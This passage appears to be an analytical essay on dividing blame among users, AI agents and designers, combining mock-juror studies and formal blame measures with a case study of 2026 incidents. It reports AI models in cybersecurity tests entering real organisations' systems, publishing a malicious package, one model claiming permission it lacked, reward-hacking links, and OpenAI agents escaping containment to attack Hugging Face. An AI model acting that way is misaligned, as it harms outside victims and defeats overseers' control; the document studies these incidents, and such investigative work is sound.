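|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hack | 87 | 57 | 0.99 |
| Carrying out an ordered hack | 87 | 47 | 1.51 |
| Only asking for money | 50 | 26 | 0.73 |
| Choosing to hack and doing it | 94 | 74 | 0.94 |

The human gets 20 to 40 points more in every row. The figures come from separate studies whose participants had average ages of 38 and 45, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

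Under the symmetry axiom for Shapley shares, a party can't receive more blame simply for being human. Shares can differ if the parties knew different things or would have lost different amounts by refusing. Participants thought that a human following orders could foresee the losses better than an AI agent could (76 versus 52), so a score based on each party's own beliefs would also be higher for the human. But they also rated the human as more of a cause (84 versus 62). A test of actual causation would not produce that difference, because in both stories the hack depended on whoever carried it out.

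People don't reliably assign equal fault to parties they rate the same, even when all the parties are humans or companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. The jurors first answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. When these answers ranked one party above another, the higher party got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the jurors' shares were shuffled at random. When the answers were identical, the two shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random. The jurors may have seen differences of degree that yes-or-no answers couldn't capture. Still, their judgements fit the ranking much better than they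 fit symmetry, the principle that parties rated the same should get equal fault.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car approaches. The driver's AI assistant is either off or giving warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashes or avoids a crash. Each participant read one version and rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

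After a crash, having the assistant on raised its responsibility rating by 47 points (effect size 0.95) and lowered the driver's by 28 (0.54). When the driver avoided the crash, having it on raised the assistant's rating by 137 points (3.49) and lowered the driver's by 43 (0.95). Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants consistently described the assistant as a tool, although they held it responsible.

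In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI assistant with a device that didn't use AI, and used only the story with the crash. Turning the device on didn't raise its rating. They conclude that people share responsibility with a device only when it involves AI. The driver's ratings support this less clearly, because they still fell by 17 points when the device was on. The effect wasn't significant in their regression, but the confidence interval they report for the drop excludes zero.

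The two devices play similar roles and give similar information, so any measure based on what would otherwise have happened should treat them alike. Another result is easier to reconcile with the formal measures. People held the active AI assistant 86 points more responsible for a safe outcome than for a crash. Longin and colleagues regard this difference as a bias, but a formal score would also credit the assistant for safety and not blame it for a crash, because a sound warning makes safety more likely and a crash less likely.

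### Adding and removing parties

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, with 160 participants, added the designer, whom they call the developer. In the first story, Brown orders the hack, and the designer knew from tests that the AI agent could suggest attacks on banks but released it to beat competitors. In the second, Brown only asks for money, and the designer had failed to run adequate tests. Participants rated the designer's blame at 78 in the first story and 82 in the second, and gave the designer almost the same ratings for causality. In the second story, they blamed the designer more than the AI agent (68, effect size 0.46) and far more than the user (36, effect size 1.55).

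These ratings fit the pre-policy way of judging a designer, not the post-policy way, which would give a score of 0. Participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without the designer's contribution at only about 28 out of 100.

Adding a designer to the model changes some of the formal measures but not others. In the deployment example, the user and the AI agent have Shapley shares of 0.3 and 0.5 when they are the only players, and 0.2 and 0.3 when the designer is included. The user's individual score stays at 0.54 with S = 10, because the user's own options haven't changed. Baier and colleagues intend their Shapley-based values for comparing players within one game, not across models, so a smaller share in a larger game doesn't mean that the user behaved better.

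The next table gives the blame ratings for the stories in which Brown only asks for money.

| Story | User | AI agent | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45 | 78 | – |
| Second study, which mentions Brown's political campaign | 50 | 74 | – |
| Designer added | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI agent split in two | 28 | Language model 70, agentic tool 79 | – |

Carro and Lagnado compare the third row with the second and conclude that adding the designer lowers the user's blame (p = 0.044) and causality (p = 0.040) but not the AI agent's. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because they found no significant difference between the changes in the two parties' ratings for causality, blame or foreseeability. The story with the designer also leaves out the campaign, which makes the first study a closer match. Compared with that study, blame falls by about 9 points for the user and 10 for the AI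 agent. This comparison is also imperfect, because the story with the designer adds that Brown left the AI agent unsupervised while he went shopping.

From either starting point, the user and the AI agent together lose only about 19 points of blame, while the designer receives 82. Participants were therefore not dividing a fixed total of blame, whereas the Shapley value does divide a fixed total.

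When Brown ordered the hack, adding the designer didn't lower his blame (87 before, 88 after), even though participants' rating of how likely the losses would have been without him rose from 24 to 59. A score based on the difference he made should have dropped sharply. His blame probably didn't drop because he intended the hack in this story. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls blame corresponds roughly to their blameworthiness together with intention.

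The fifth study, also with 160 participants, left out the designer and split the AI agent into a language model that plans the hack and an agentic tool that carries it out. When Brown only asked for money, participants rated the tool as somewhat more of a cause than the language model (78 against 69, effect size 0.34) and somewhat more blameworthy (effect size 0.30). When he ordered the hack, their ratings of the two parts didn't differ significantly.

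The split also lowered the user's blame to 28, well below the figures in the first two rows, although Brown did nothing differently. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI agent's causality rating fell too, from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone. The two parts average about 74, so the fall may be only about 6 points.

Splitting an agent into parts affects Shapley shares in a similar way. Suppose the AI agent in the deployment example consists of a planner and an executor, either of which could refuse the shortcut. In a game without the designer, this split lowers the user's share from 0.3 to 0.2 and gives the two parts 0.3 each. The user's individual score doesn't change. A user's lawyer could therefore reduce the user's share of responsibility, both in the Shapley calculation and in jurors' intuitions, by describing the AI agent as a collection of components.

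Courts have to leave the AI system out when they divide fault. Nguyen and colleagues first let mock jurors assign fault to the system, and 36% did so in at least one of two cases. The jurors then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 73% of the 97 divisions that had given the AI system some fault, the victim or the user received a larger share than before. In 27%, at least one of them received more than if the juror had scaled up the remaining shares proportionally.

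In the deployment example, scaling up the designer's and user's shares to absorb the AI agent's gives the designer 0.48 and the user 0.32. Treating the agent as a tool gives similar shares, 0.5 and 0.3. Passing the agent's whole share to the designer gives 0.6 and 0.2. The formal treatment of tools therefore also moves some blame to the user, but less than a substantial minority of jurors did.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

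A party that knows the harm will happen whatever it does gets an individual blame score of 0. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (Engl, 2022) provides evidence on whether people agree, from a laboratory experiment with 99 participants in Cologne. In the experiment's stories, which contain no AI, persons A and B make choices that lead to an event. Participants rated A as not at all, a little, medium or very responsible for the event. They earned €6 if their answer for a randomly chosen story was the most common one in their session, so the results reflect what people expect others to think.

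Each participant saw two versions of a story side by side.

| Story | First version | Second version | "Very" responsible, first / second | "Not at all", second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both choose the option that leads to the event | Both choices were needed | Either was enough | 58% / 35% | 6% |
| The event happens because A and B choose the same option | B had a 90% chance of choosing it | B had a 10% chance | 88% / 27% | 12% |
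| A leaves the decision to B | The event needed both A's choice and B's | The event would also have followed from A's other option | 26% / 5% | 26% |
| A brings about the event immediately | B would have prevented it with probability 0.9 | B would have prevented it with probability 0.1 | 87% / 41% | 0% |

All four differences are significant and in the direction Engl predicted. His measure combines Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with the degree one could have expected beforehand.

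In the first story, A's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition falls from 1 when both choices were needed to 1/2 when either was enough, which fits participants' answers. The Shapley value doesn't fit them, since it gives A half the blame in both versions. Given knowledge of B's choice, A's individual score falls from 1 to 0, but only 6% of participants thought A bore no responsibility when either choice was enough.

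In the second story, A's individual score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first version and 0 in the second, where A's other option would have made the event more likely. Most participants still held A at least a little responsible. The fourth story supports including policies in the model, because people's judgements depend on what B would have done even though B never acts.

*Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with real money. Five voters voted in turn on how to divide a sum between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. Their rewards and punishments depended mostly on how each voter had voted and whether that vote was pivotal.

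### Is the measure wrong, or the intuition?

One can argue that a mismatch with people's intuitions counts against the measure, because intuitions were the reason for accepting it. Bob's case guided the choice of S, and the fishermen's case led to the introduction of group blame. It would be inconsistent to rely on intuitions when building a measure and dismiss them when they disagree with it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin raise a similar objection to the Shapley value, which can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a joint task.

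The opposing argument is that intuitions respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as whether a warning device uses AI. A formal measure can correct for this. Some philosophers would go further and reject any blame for the AI agent, so they would treat a blame rating of 74 for an AI agent as a mistake. According to *Instrumental Robots*, those who think current AI can't be responsible have to find a relation between people and the AI's harmful outcomes that makes the people responsible.

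Friedenberg and Halpern think their definitions might be useful guides even if they don't match people's judgements exactly. They also say their notion captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". This caution is reasonable, but it makes the descriptive claim hard to test, since one could attribute any mismatch to a different sense of the word.

It seems best to judge each mismatch separately. If an AI agent is less able than a human to refuse an order, the lower ratings for obedient AI agents are partly right, and the analyst should add the difference to the model. The drop in the user's blame when a story replaces one AI agent with two looks more like an error, because the user's conduct and the hack stay the same. The individual score of 0 when either choice alone was enough is a fault in the measure, at least as an account of responsibility. Almost nobody in Engl's experiment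 agreed with that score, and Beckers's firing squad example is an independent reason to reject it.

Engl's results are also better evidence of considered judgement, because his participants could compare the two versions and still judged them differently, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants each read only one story. Showing people the whole and the divided AI agent side by side would test whether they still blame the user less.

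## Applying the method to a real incident of 2026

Participants in these experiments were told exactly who had ordered what and who knew what, but someone investigating a real incident has to find this out and often can't. Four incidents at the AI company Anthropic are a good test of the method because the company has published an unusual amount about them, including what its models did when researchers reran the incidents with part of the record changed.

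In each incident, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth and examined the first three in much more depth.

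In the case that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation.

### Who decided what, and who knew what

Anthropic was both the designer, because it trained the model, and the user, because it wrote the prompt and ran the test. Another company, Irregular, built the test environment. A MAID lets one player make several decisions, so the simplest game for the Mythos 5 case has three players: Anthropic, Irregular and the AI agent.

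| Variable | Who decides | Public | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | It trained two versions and chose the one without certain safety exercises | How often the other version would have done the same |
| Prompt | Anthropic | It described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to search | Why it set no limits |
| Checks on the connection | Anthropic and Irregular | Neither knew that the connection was open | Whose job it was to close it, and what a check would have cost |
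| Connection | Chance, given the checks | Open | How likely such an error was |
| Evidence the model saw | Chance, given the connection and the model's earlier actions | The transcript | How clear it should have been to the model |
| Action | AI agent | It published the package and entered the database | What it believed |
| Harm | Chance, given the connection and the action | Which kinds of system it affected | The losses to their owners |

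Harm required both an open connection and a model that used it. As in the deployment example, questions about training have to be pre-policy.

Treating Anthropic as one player means that what it knew as a designer also counts when we judge its blame as a tester. Its earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the same recklessness. Anthropic can't say, as an outside customer might, that it had relied on the designer's assurances. Splitting the company into two players would also tend to lower Irregular's Shapley share.

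### What the harm depended on

The configuration error and the model's action were both but-for causes. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred in an isolated environment, and they also would not have occurred if the models had stopped. If a check by either company would have found the open connection, each company's failure to check was a but-for cause too, as in the checking game. Karimian and colleagues' rule that doing nothing is never a cause would clear both companies, which is hard to accept here.

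Whether the prompt was a cause depends on what the alternative prompt would have been. The reruns help here because researchers returned a model to a chosen point in its transcript, changed one thing and let it continue.

| Model | What researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test about 45% of the time, much as it did without the signs |
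| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real business | Acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
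| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up without penalty | Gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

These are post-policy interventions but not counterfactuals, since each rerun draws fresh randomness. Mythos 5 left the bounds of the test in the real run, but it did so in fewer than half of the unchanged reruns that started where it committed to its plan. So we usually can't infer from a rate across reruns what would have happened in the original run.

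A rate of zero is an exception, because if the outright statement always prevents the model from publishing the package, it would have done so on that occasion too, whatever the noise. However, this applies only to the original route, because in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to publish, and it might have mistaken another real system for a simulation.

Nobody could have given the model that statement without knowing that the connection was open, and a tester who knew would presumably have closed it. Realistically, the testers could only have taken precautions that didn't depend on knowing this, such as limiting the search to named systems. In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The later reruns make this less certain, because the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns and Mythos 5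 took nearly 1,900 actions. But limits given at the start might have worked, before the model had committed to a plan. Reruns from the beginning would test this better.

There is less evidence about training. One version of Mythos 5 was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a blocked task could not be done. Anthropic chose the other version, and now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. Researchers later resumed the model's training from a midpoint, using a broader set of such exercises. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the retrained copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

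That is a real pre-policy comparison, which few investigations will have. But a score for biased reasoning isn't a probability of harm, and Anthropic has expanded its set of exercises since it made the choice. Its alternative at the time was the first version, which the company says behaved similarly, at slightly different rates.

### How much blame each party deserves

Nobody has published the risk each party should have expected or the cost of its alternatives, so any numerical blame score would be made up. The formula still shows which facts the scores depend on.

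If Anthropic and Irregular were each sure that the connection was closed, each company's score for not checking, based on its own beliefs, is near 0. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If each justifiably thought that the other had dealt with the connection, this is an epistemic void, like the one created by the manual and the contract in the checking game.

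Not knowing about the connection is a weaker excuse for the later incidents. The earliest of the four happened in January 2026, in the same partner's environment, and the next ones came in April. A tester who should have read January's logs should have known about the connection by April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and acknowledges that both companies could have examined their records more thoroughly.

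An easy precaution can matter more than a difficult one, as with the designer's missing warning in the deployment example. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept it from doing so. A working exit would probably have been easy to provide, though it might have made the tests less informative if models gave up too soon.

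On the training choice, Anthropic's beliefs at the time count in its favour. Its tests had shown only a small decline in alignment, within the variation it had seen between training runs, so it expected only a small rise in risk. It also had some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. A critic could reply that staff preferred the chosen version because it was more usable, and that wanting a more attractive product is a doubtful excuse for putting outsiders at risk.

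The AI agent's score depends mostly on whose beliefs count. Mythos 5's stated beliefs implied that it was harming nobody. To see what it could have recognised, researchers showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of real systems. The model had clearly made that judgement about three outputs during the run, or about 1%.

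Anthropic treats this gap as evidence of bias, but the copies saw the outputs without the preceding context, which included the false assurance that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may come from what the testers told the model rather than from how it reasoned. Showing the copies the original prompt with each output would help separate these two causes.

The assurance only partly excuses the model. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it never systematically tested whether the internet it was using was real. That omission makes it fairer to apply the stricter epistemic standard.

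### What each party intended

No public evidence suggests misuse. The testers asked for an attack on a fictional target, and they would have had the same reason to run the test even if it could not have harmed any outsider.

Mythos 5 intended to get the hidden information, and it entered the security company's database as a means to that end. By the intention test, it probably did not intend to harm a real company. If it had, it should not have stopped when it learned beyond doubt that the host was real. The fifteen installations look like side effects, since the model had aimed the package at the fictional company. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

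Mythos 5 was reckless about whether there were real victims. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but was reckless about whether the company had agreed, assuming that it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission, but whenever researchers asked who had given it, the model conceded that nobody had.

### Did the objective reward it?

Whether the recklessness came from the objective or from the AI agent itself depends on which policies were optimal. Working that out requires knowing the training rewards, which Anthropic hasn't published.

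Some evidence counts against blaming the objective. The share of training episodes that Anthropic flagged because Mythos 5 argued its way around a constraint fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it. Behaviour that training consistently rewards should become more common. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that many training tasks were simulations, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. A model that was careful with real systems could have earned just as much reward in those tasks. On this explanation, the recklessness was the agent's own, although the designer might have foreseen it.

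Other evidence points towards the objective. Anthropic suspects that *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its training tasks, is the main reason some models try to leave their test environments more often than others. Its researchers built a simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of eight production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Training can therefore produce such behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

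### Misaligned behaviour and a tester's mistake

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it called the models' behaviour misaligned, having concluded that its first judgement relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It still described the configuration error as the "proximate cause".

The two parts of the later verdict are compatible, because the harm depended on both the open connection and the reckless model. Misalignment explains why the model acted as it did. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm without making the model any less reckless.

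In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which an accidental connection can't explain. This test differed in other ways from the one behind the incidents disclosed in July, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is evidence against blaming those incidents on the configuration error alone.

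### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI, like Anthropic, was both the designer and the test operator. But OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them, while Claude's connection was already open. In the causal game for OpenAI's case, the connection depends on what the agents do, so the designer's knowledge of their abilities matters more.

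The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about the epistemic state to use when judging OpenAI. The Attorney General alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, an allegation about its actual beliefs. He also alleges that it "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own beliefs are enough to make its blame score high if it ignored the signs, but if it missed them, the score is high only by the standard of what it should have known.

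Bonta says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Their dates are more informative than the total, because only incidents before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This does little to answer the charge of foreseeability, because if every lab knew of the problem, a reasonable developer would have expected it. The reply would be stronger if it concerned costs, for instance by showing that no lab had an affordable way to contain such models.

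Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He doesn't ask the court to divide the harm between designer, tester and AI agent. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he repeated his allegations, which were still unproven, in a newsletter on 22 November.

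### Finding out whose agent it was

Both companies' incidents also show that victims may not know whom to put in the model. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *agent attribution*, which means using something an AI agent did to find the operator who deployed it. This is difficult because the victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the company that hosts the language model has logs linked to accounts but can't see what the agent did elsewhere.

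Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive marker, called a *canary*, in something the agent will read. An authorised body, such as a police force, then asks the hosting company to search a short period of its logs for the marker. If the operator isn't trying to hide, the marker can be an unusual reference code. An operator who is hiding might remove the code by rewriting everything before the language model receives it. They therefore also use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing the marker makes the agent worse at its job. They report near-perfect detection for the simple codes.

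The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and reads the marker, and the hosting company searches its logs honestly. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the hosting company keeps the request secret from the operator. That is impossible when the host is also the operator, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and such a company may have reasons to report that it found nothing. Even a successful search identifies only an account, whose holder may have been malicious, careless or the victim of someone who hijacked the agent. Deciding which requires analysing the rest of the causal game.

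### Records that would narrow the answer

For the Mythos 5 case, the most useful records would be these:

- The rewards for the flagged training episodes. If reckless episodes earned more than careful ones, the fault lies more with the objective.
- Runs of both versions of Mythos 5 in a sealed copy of the test. The difference between their rates would estimate the effect of the choice that Anthropic actually made.
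- Runs from the first action with one factor changed, such as the assurance about the internet, the limits on the search or the option to give up. Edits partway through leave the model with a plan that it has already begun.
- The contract and messages between Anthropic and Irregular, which could show who was supposed to close the connection and what each company believed.
- Network logs from January onwards, which could show when either company could first have noticed the error.

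The model may correctly treat a sealed rerun as fake, and more data won't remove this weakness. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those it treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. A rerun realistic enough to convince the model would be better evidence, but it is hard to build.

The companies under examination hold most of the records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In the OpenAI case, the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, an outside investigator can't yet tell which warnings OpenAI ignored and which it missed.
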